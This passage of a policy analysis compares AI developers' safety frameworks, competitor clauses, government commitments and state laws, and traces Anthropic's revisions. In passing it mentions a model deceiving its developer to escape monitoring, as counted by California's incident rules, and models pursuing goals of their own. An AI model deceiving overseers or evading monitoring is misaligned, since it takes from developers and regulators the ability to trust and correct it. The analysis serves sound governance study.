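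Anthropic's competitor terms, in Appendix A, instead set out when rivals' conduct obliges the company to be more careful. The first two terms apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it does, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
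- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong argument of its own. It must match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell, and delay until it can.
- **General upleveling.** A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but needn't delay anything.

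Appendix A gives Anthropic no duty to wait if two rivals are close behind it, one careful and one careless. Anthropic isn't in the lead in the required sense, because it has competition, and not all its competitors have strong safety measures. It might still have to copy a good idea from the careful rival. Anthropic would also have no duty to wait if the second rival were careful but Anthropic lacked strong evidence of that. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to say which scenario applies.

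OpenAI's wording is therefore stricter than Anthropic's when evidence about competitors is unclear. OpenAI can't use section 4.3 to relax its safeguards unless it can confirm what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic is free to proceed because it has a duty to delay only if the evidence is clear. This assumes that the committee doesn't use the baseline in section 4.2 to avoid the confirmation requirement.

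Anthropic is stricter about who must approve. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Where Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on this argument, the report must also:

- compare the company's models and safeguards with its competitors';
- explain how the comparison affected the decision;
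- describe the benefits of continuing;
- describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Anthropic must acknowledge significant absolute risk even where it believes its own contribution to the total is small. These requirements are a real burden, and the last resembles the lobbying in METR's clause. But someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a "major" role, and the policy gives judgment calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Without a finding that it did, only that officer and the chief executive would approve the report.

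### Does a rival's carelessness justify less care?

Anthropic shares METR's worry that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace of AI development. It adds that the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is strongest for misuse such as cyberattacks, where someone refused by one model can turn to another. If a capable model with no safeguards is freely available, another company's strict refusals mostly inconvenience legitimate users, including people trying to fix the security flaws that attackers exploit.

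The argument for a competitor clause is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own systems. If a rival fails to monitor the AI agents working in its laboratory, a second company's unmonitored agents are no safer, and they add another chance of disaster. The same is true of any weapon that only the second company's model could help to build. OpenAI's clause nonetheless covers all three of its tracked areas, including AI self-improvement, and relies on the judgment about overall risk to separate justified uses of the clause from unjustified ones.

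That judgment can fail even when everyone makes it honestly. Suppose one careless developer releases a dangerous model, and ten others relax their safeguards in response, each adding 3% to the risk that the first one created. Each could report in good faith that it hadn't meaningfully increased the overall risk, yet together they would have added 30%. Each new release also becomes part of the baseline that the next company cites. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents any one company from sinking to the level of the least careful developer, but it allows the whole group to settle just above that level. It would be better for companies to estimate how total risk would change if every developer in the same position did the same thing, but neither company commits to doing this.

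These clauses allow a company to do more than they require. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence stating that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that in late November the company postponed training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Postponing training counts against the idea that competition makes restraint impossible for a single company, but six weeks or so is a modest test, and Anthropic's policy did not require the delay.

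Both companies would prefer rules that bind everyone. Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and on the same day OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Common rules would remove much of the case for competitor clauses, since a company would have less reason to fear that its restraint merely helps a careless rival. Until such rules exist, the answers to the five questions about any pledge depend on what each company has written for itself.

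| Question | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the trigger? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk is decisive. | The chief executive or a designate, advised by an internal committee. The board can reverse the decision. |
| What does leaving cost? | A change in safeguards must appear in a later report. Relying on marginal risk requires extra approval and disclosure. | Lowering safeguards under section 4.3 requires a public acknowledgment. Finding lighter safeguards "sufficient" under section 4.2 does not. |
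| Which way may revisions go? | Either way. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and the new text may appear on the day it takes effect. | Either way. The advisory committee recommends changes and leadership decides, with no stated notice period. |
| How soon do outsiders learn? | Through regular risk reports, with separate updates for some models. | With major releases, though OpenAI may redact or summarize the results. |
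| Who can demand performance? | The board. The Trust can order an outside review, and staff can report breaches. The policy gives outsiders no power to enforce it. | The board, which can order a different course of action. Staff can raise concerns. The framework gives outsiders no power to enforce it. |

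## What government-brokered commitments and laws say

Outsiders can't enforce Anthropic's or OpenAI's framework. Governments have tried to change that, first by collecting promises from many companies at once and later by passing laws. Under the earliest promises, companies committed to less than they do in the frameworks. The laws give officials powers, though mostly over documents that the companies still write themselves.

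### The White House commitments

The seven companies that made promises at the White House in July 2023 limited them to very few models. The full text, reproduced in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, applies commitments about particular models only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover every later model more powerful than those examples. If the frontier moves with each release, a company has to test a model only if it is more powerful than everything already on the market. The second company to build a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon would then not have to test it if it was no more powerful than the first.

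The September version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. This covered companies behind the leaders but excluded models less advanced than a company's own best. A company might keep its best model behind monitoring and let anyone download a slightly weaker one with the same dangerous ability. The commitments wouldn't cover the downloadable model, though it is probably the riskier release because nobody can monitor or recall it.

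Neither version sets a level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. The companies promised to test major public releases and to publish the results where doing so was responsible. A company could find that its model helps with biological weapons, publish a summary, release the model the same day and still keep its specific promises. The Associated Press (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the commitments also didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

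The companies intend their 2023 promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is reasonable in principle, because a good law would make the promises redundant, but a law could cover the same issues while requiring less. The text also does not specify who decides whether a law qualifies, or whether a state law would count. California's law covers public reporting and the security of model weights but not labels for AI-generated audio and video, which the companies also promised. A company could therefore argue that most of its promises have lapsed, and critics could dispute that any have.

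### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed up at Seoul in May 2024 agreed to a text announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples. It also promised to go ahead with a model only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. "In the extreme", if it can't get the risk below the threshold, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

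The company makes both judgments. It should define its thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but none of them has a veto. The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do this.

The revision clause may be more important. It allows companies' "approaches", as detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, to "evolve in the future" as long as the companies explain the change publicly, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. The promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so read literally, the clause lets a company revise its central promise too. Only three broad outcomes are fixed: effective risk management, accountability and appropriate transparency. The drafters may well have meant only that testing methods could change, since the clause begins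 by citing the state of the science, but no court or committee can settle which reading is right.

Companies may also withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Officials could therefore learn of a problem well before the public does, but the commitments give them no power to act on it.

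The one promise with a firm date was to publish a framework by the next summit, and the commitments contain no penalty for missing that date. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the signatories the week before that summit. Eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM, Samsung and Mistral, were missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with published policies. Some of the eight might reply that they have no frontier models as the commitments define them.

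### Europe's alternative route

The EU AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They have to evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Union's *Article 55* offers three ways to demonstrate compliance:

- The provider can follow an approved code of practice, at least until a European standard exists.
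- Once there is a European standard, the provider can follow that, and the law presumes compliance as far as the standard extends.
- A provider that does neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

The third route allows alternative compliance, but the Commission judges whether it is adequate. Anthropic approved its own change of tests under its first policy, whereas a provider that wanted to make a similar change under this route would have to persuade the Commission. The article doesn't define "adequate", so providers have a reason to sign the Code: if they use another method, they can't be sure it will be accepted until the Commission has assessed it.

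According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act.

The Code itself allows some substitutes. Under one of its recitals, which guide how to read the main text, signatories deserve recognition for advancing the state of the art if they can show "equal or superior" safety through more efficient means. Under another, they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Both tests concern the safety achieved, so a payment wouldn't qualify.

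The Code also reduces the work for models that resemble earlier ones. A signatory can reuse the parts of an old assessment that are still appropriate. It should publish summaries of its framework and model reports when necessary to reduce risk, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that models are exempt if they count as "similarly safe or safer". This spares a company from treating every small update as a new model. But the comparison should be with a model that went through a full assessment. Otherwise small increases in risk could add up, as they could with capability thresholds if companies measured each model against the latest rival.

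Signatories still base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether they themselves deem its systemic risks acceptable, according to a comparison of company frameworks with the Code (Future of Life Institute, 2025). But they have to describe and justify their criteria in a document that goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. They also have to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. Officials could use that estimate to prepare before a model crosses a threshold, which few other terms in this area allow.

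The terms on revision are tighter than those in the companies' own frameworks. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office gets the unredacted text within five business days after the company confirms it. At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and list any lapses with the reasons for them.

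A signatory must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The measure on updates has no waiting period, so a later change could take effect on the day of a release. It does require the framework to remain "at least state-of-the-art", so a company that wanted to weaken its safeguards would have to argue that the weaker version still meets that standard. This requirement restrains a single company better than it restrains a whole industry, because the state of the art depends on what the leading companies do.

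The Code also includes a recital meant to prevent companies from exploiting its wording. It says that every commitment should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company that followed the literal wording while its model became more dangerous would therefore have a weak defense. The voluntary frameworks usually let the company decide what its commitments mean.

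CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice but could bring a meaningful improvement only if companies adopt it widely. OpenAI has signed and, in its *Public policy agenda*, calls itself the first US company to do so.

The Commission can reject a poor justification only if its staff have the time and expertise to recognize one, so enforcement depends heavily on staffing at the AI Office. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting asked for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, but warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They also warned that nobody in the office had the job of following developments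 at the frontier.

### How California makes a voluntary text binding

California took a different approach. California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) turns each company's own framework into a legal duty, in these steps:

1. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, must write a framework and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally.
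2. The developer must comply with what it has written.
3. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring that suit.
4. A materially false statement about its compliance is a separate violation, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable.
5. The developer may rewrite the framework. After a material change it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

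*SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for lawmakers shortly before the bill passed, described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that doesn't prescribe any particular standards.

The law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, much as Cukierman and colleagues would predict for any promise when breaking it has worse consequences. In a hypothetical example, one developer's framework says that outside experts will test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release. Another developer's says that it will "apply safeguards we consider appropriate in light of all the evidence". If the first developer skips a test, the attorney general has a straightforward case. To win against the second, the state would have to show that the developer didn't really consider its safeguards appropriate.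 There is some limit to how vague a framework can be, because one that hardly described its thresholds might not comply with the law.

A company that uses an escape clause in its framework is still complying with that framework. If the framework covered by the law contained a competitor clause like OpenAI's, the company could lower its safeguards under that clause without violating the law. But the state could enforce the clause's conditions, so a company that lowered its safeguards without the public acknowledgment it had promised would be in breach. The state could enforce only the clauses in the document the law covers, and the document OpenAI wrote for this purpose contains only the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework.

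A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new text. It could change the framework on March 1, release a model on March 2 and publish the new text on March 31. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication. The attorney general could argue that the old version does, because it is still the published one and the developer must both publish a framework and comply with it. Some evidence would also be public on March 2, because the developer must publish a report by the time it releases the model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

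The penalty is small for companies of this size. A single violation costs at most 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million in response to the bill's opponents. In the invented example about pricing an exit, keeping the promise cost the developer $20 million even in an ordinary year, so a $1 million penalty would have to apply more than twenty times to change its decision. The statute doesn't explain how to count violations when, for example, a developer skips one test on a model with millions of users.

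Reputational damage is probably the larger deterrent. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and customers would presumably take a court's finding more seriously than an accusation. The law also helps the state find breaches by protecting staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Lawmakers removed contractors from the whistleblower protection.

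### Who learns what, and when

California's deadlines depend on the event, and much of the information never reaches the public.

| Event | Deadline | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new or substantially modified model | On or before release | The public |
| Material change to a framework | Within 30 days | The public |
| Critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
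| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The Office of Emergency Services |

Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about incidents. So officials may know about an incident within two weeks, while customers wait months for a description that doesn't name the company.

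The definition of an incident is also narrow. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or some wider catastrophe, and by then a warning is too late to help. The main exception is deception by a model. This counts even if nobody has been hurt, provided that the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

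Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years so that an investigator can later check whether the stated reasons were true.

### Marginal risk and equivalence in California

The law deals with marginal risk more carefully than the company frameworks do. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that anyone could get in much the same form elsewhere, so a developer isn't responsible for a model that repeats information found in a library book. But the other source can't be a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. This keeps each careless release from becoming part of the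 baseline for the next, at least in deciding which risks the law covers. A company can still give rivals' conduct some weight when it writes its own thresholds.

SB 53 also contains a well-designed alternative compliance clause, which covers only incident reporting and doesn't let a company replace its safeguards. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. If it fails to meet them, it has violated the California law, so it can't use the substitute to escape a penalty. The office judges equivalence in advance and must withdraw the option if the federal standards are no longer equivalent.

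The law also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. This exception is harder to assess, because a developer helps write its own contracts and could in principle negotiate a term that excuses it from a state duty. The agency would have to agree, though, and the exception should be small because it covers only strict conflicts.

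### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but requires faster reporting. From January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California usually allows (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

Illinois will require the independent audits that California dropped. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required them from 2030, but lawmakers removed them in the same round of changes that cut the penalty. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits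 don't begin until 2028.

Audits could make a framework much easier to enforce. California's attorney general has to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a published report or a visible failure, whereas an auditor can ask for the test results every year. How much audits improve safety depends on the standard auditors apply. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with lax thresholds can still pass. An auditor who could also report that the thresholds were too lax would put some pressure on the company to tighten them.

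### The proposals of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI and the UK government each proposed limits that would apply to every leading developer. Such limits could fix the main weakness of the state laws, which is that they let each company set its own thresholds.

OpenAI put forward the principles that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. In a statement quoted by Landymore, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human abilities grew. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves only after a developer demonstrates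 sufficient safeguards is still a constraint, though this depends on who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported a week earlier that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, was proposing it as a shared metric. On average, a model with a perplexity of eight is as unsure about the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely words. A lower score means a better model, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

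A number of this kind has an advantage over phrases like "significant help", because two examiners with the same model and text should get the same score. But the score depends on the chosen text and on how the model divides it into pieces. Further training and better tools can also make a model more dangerous without improving its score. A company could report the score of a weaker version, and an examiner would need access to the unreleased model to rule that out.

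The number also has to correspond to something that matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Someone would have to work out the perplexity at which monitoring starts to fail. The proposal doesn't give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI has elsewhere argued that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and it supports mandatory national rules with common testing and independent assessment. Such a law could provide the examiner and penalty that the proposal lacks.

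The UK proposal starts with checks on AI and its developers and leaves limits for later. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. It has four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

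Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. At a committee hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister quoted the institute's view that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. The institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. For now, the government has asked companies to be transparent and offered to help evaluate their models. The four guardrails don't include a capability threshold, a duty to stop or a penalty. They also don't specify who would choose the independent experts or whether a company could refuse them access.

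The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the end of the 2024 Seoul summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including a point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. They were to work on proposals "over the coming months". Two and a half years later, neither November proposal contains a threshold that a developer could be found to have crossed.

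## How the frameworks have been revised

Company frameworks contain thresholds that a developer could cross, but each company can rewrite its own framework. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions of its policy, while Google DeepMind was on its third and OpenAI on its second. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to study because its policy ends with a log of changes, usually with reasons.

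The table classifies Anthropic's main changes as stricter or looser. A change counts as stricter if it requires the company to do more or gives someone else more power over the company, and as looser if it does the opposite.

| Version | Main changes | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | First version | | |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Six months between some tests instead of three; no fixed safety buffer | Looser | Rushed tests were worse, and the science couldn't support a precise buffer |
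| | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided prompts more study, not automatic safeguards | Looser | That ability alone doesn't justify them |
| | New threshold for AI research; outside experts comment on assessments | Stricter | AI progress could outrun testing |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programs | Stricter | To clarify which abilities need stronger safeguards |
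| | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance | Looser | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Looser | The main threats don't depend on theft by staff |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | No promise to pause | Looser | A lone pause might not make the world safer |
| | Risk Reports, a public roadmap, some outside review | Stricter | More openness and accountability |
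| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Research threshold reworded | Mixed | Readers found it unclear |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approves the reviewers | Stricter | None given |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold reworded | Mixed | To match the threat better |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Research threshold harder to meet; fewer staff see full reports | Looser | To capture runaway progress; to protect sensitive information |
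| | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Stricter | It already did so |

Six entries are looser, five are stricter and two are mixed, but these totals say little because dropping the promise to pause and disclosing redactions each count as one entry. Nearly all the stricter changes of 2026 concern reporting and review, while the looser ones include changes to the promise to stop and to the point at which a threshold applies.

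Anthropic also chooses what goes into the log, and its list of notable changes for version 2.0 leaves out a change to the escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let it do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could happen through ordinary competition.

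Some changes are hard to code as stricter or looser. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the novel-weapons threshold covered a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately funded team of experts to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has required a more capable model, able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be about as harmful as COVID-19.

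### Looser tests and a narrower security standard

The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in "effective compute" away from a dangerous ability. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of its use. Anthropic retested after every fourfold increase, so a model that passed should have stayed below the threshold until its next test. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

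On the day it made that change, Anthropic admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. Besides swapping the placeholder tasks, it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. The new policy relaxed or clarified the rules behind three of these lapses, and Anthropic promised to track the fourth. It concluded that it needed more flexibility in its policies and better tracking of its own compliance.

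Anthropic's main argument for doubling the interval was that a quarterly schedule made its teams run tests when they should have been improving them. The three-day delay alone would be a poor reason. Anthropic also kept the fourfold trigger, so the longer interval mostly affects improvements made after a model's initial training. Losing the buffer seems more serious. If Anthropic couldn't measure the margin, the old rule offered less protection than it appeared to, but the new one lets the company decide how much margin is enough.

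The most awkwardly timed revision was Anthropic's May 2025 change to its third-level security standard. Previously, the only attackers the standard didn't have to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the standard for the first time.

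Anthropic argued that a novice who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to jailbreak a model than to get hold of stolen weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. This is reasonable, but a single theft could put a model without safeguards into circulation. Karnofsky has since said that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought the company was aiming to stop even technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. The amendment seems to have settled the disagreement in favor of the interpretation that Anthropic could meet.

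Other revisions also came close to model releases. Version 2.0 preceded an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a week. OpenAI published its second framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3. But developers release models so often that this will sometimes happen by chance. If a company releases a model every ten weeks, a randomly chosen date will be two and a half weeks from the nearest release on average. Companies also have good reason to review their rules before a launch. The insider change stands out because it altered the standard that Anthropic was about to apply.

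In the second version of its framework, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, leaving it to other policies, and introduced the competitor clause in section 4.3. It has since decided to rewrite the framework again. Google DeepMind first published its framework on May 17, 2024. In the second version, on February 4, 2025, it added recommended security levels and an approach to AI systems that deceive their developers, but warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In the third, on September 22, 2025, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its two main rivals had already made some of their safeguards conditional on what others did.

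### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public promise that Anthropic won't build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it has measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place, it has to pause. The escape clause that qualifies this appears only in a footnote.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment and several others:

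- The list of required safeguards for future levels of ability went. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation to the whole industry.
- Anthropic merged two thresholds for automated research into one, close to the higher of the two. Crossing the lower one would have obliged it to publish an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own.
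- Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the risks covered, along with references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this, but suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic dropped the lower research threshold at a convenient time, two weeks after admitting that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached that level. However, the company's new Risk Reports continue some of the work of the sabotage reports it was already publishing.

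Anthropic also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy began with strong protections that the company could lower if competitors didn't match them. The new one begins with weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The company didn't lower any existing protections.

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with its Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap contains dated goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search those records for security threats. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

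The external review introduced with the Risk Reports was compulsory only in narrow circumstances. The April 2026 revision let the Trust request a review at any time, which is an improvement if the Trust is independent. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested and the Trust as having general authority to elect a majority of the board. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

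### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic judged the old policy a partial success. The policy had pushed the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. California, New York and the EU later began to require such documents by law.

But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and this mostly failed. The evidence on biological risk stayed too ambiguous to make a strong case, partly because stronger models were available by the time the long laboratory studies finished. The US government had also shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

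The next level of safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective-action problem, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. An executive at the company similarly told *TIME* that unilateral commitments make no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

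The weak point of this argument is that it treats rivals' behavior as fixed. Anthropic itself cites competitors' copying of the policy as evidence of its success. Copying a document is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, but it still suggests that a leading developer can influence the others. The argument also depends on how close the competition is. A six-month pause delays the arrival of the most dangerous models by six months if the leader is a year ahead, but by only a month if its rivals are a month behind.

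Karnofsky goes further than the official argument and doubts that the competition is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies near the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic simply as an opportunity. In the earlier example of two developers, each earned 3 if both kept a safeguard and 1 if both dropped it, so a conditional promise could persuade both to keep it. A developer that earned 3.5 when both dropped the safeguard would prefer racing to mutual restraint, and a conditional promise would not change its choice. If Karnofsky is right about such companies, Anthropic's remaining commitments about competitors can't do much to restrain them either, and only an outside rule could.

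Karnofsky's other argument is about the effect on Anthropic's own work. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, but it had no plausible way to secure its model weights against state attackers by then without a pause, potentially of years. Staff responded by working on security in small steps and hoping the requirement wouldn't take effect soon. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals work better, just as a runner is likely to go faster when chasing a personal record than a world record.

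Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to approve of it, with reservations. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would reward it for understating how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

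Williams and Freund still have substantial reservations. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund would have liked it to promise minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither commitment would have put the company far behind its competitors, so the collective-action argument doesn't explain why Anthropic made neither.

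### The case that Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. The evidence includes a reply by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger to a critic who said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger called the conditions "very clear", accused the critic of not having read the policy and quoted its commitment to pause scaling whenever safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

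Critics also see a pattern in Anthropic's assurances. Several had understood from employees that the company wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, they heard that it had never strictly promised not to. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that the scaling policy then became the new reason to trust the company. These assurances had influenced people's decisions about whether to support Anthropic.

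The escape clause in version 2 gave Anthropic less freedom than it has now, although the usual reply to critics is that the policy always allowed revisions and always had an escape clause. The version 2 clause applied when another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that Anthropic would add little risk by going ahead. Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0, the company can go ahead even if it is the first to reach a threshold.

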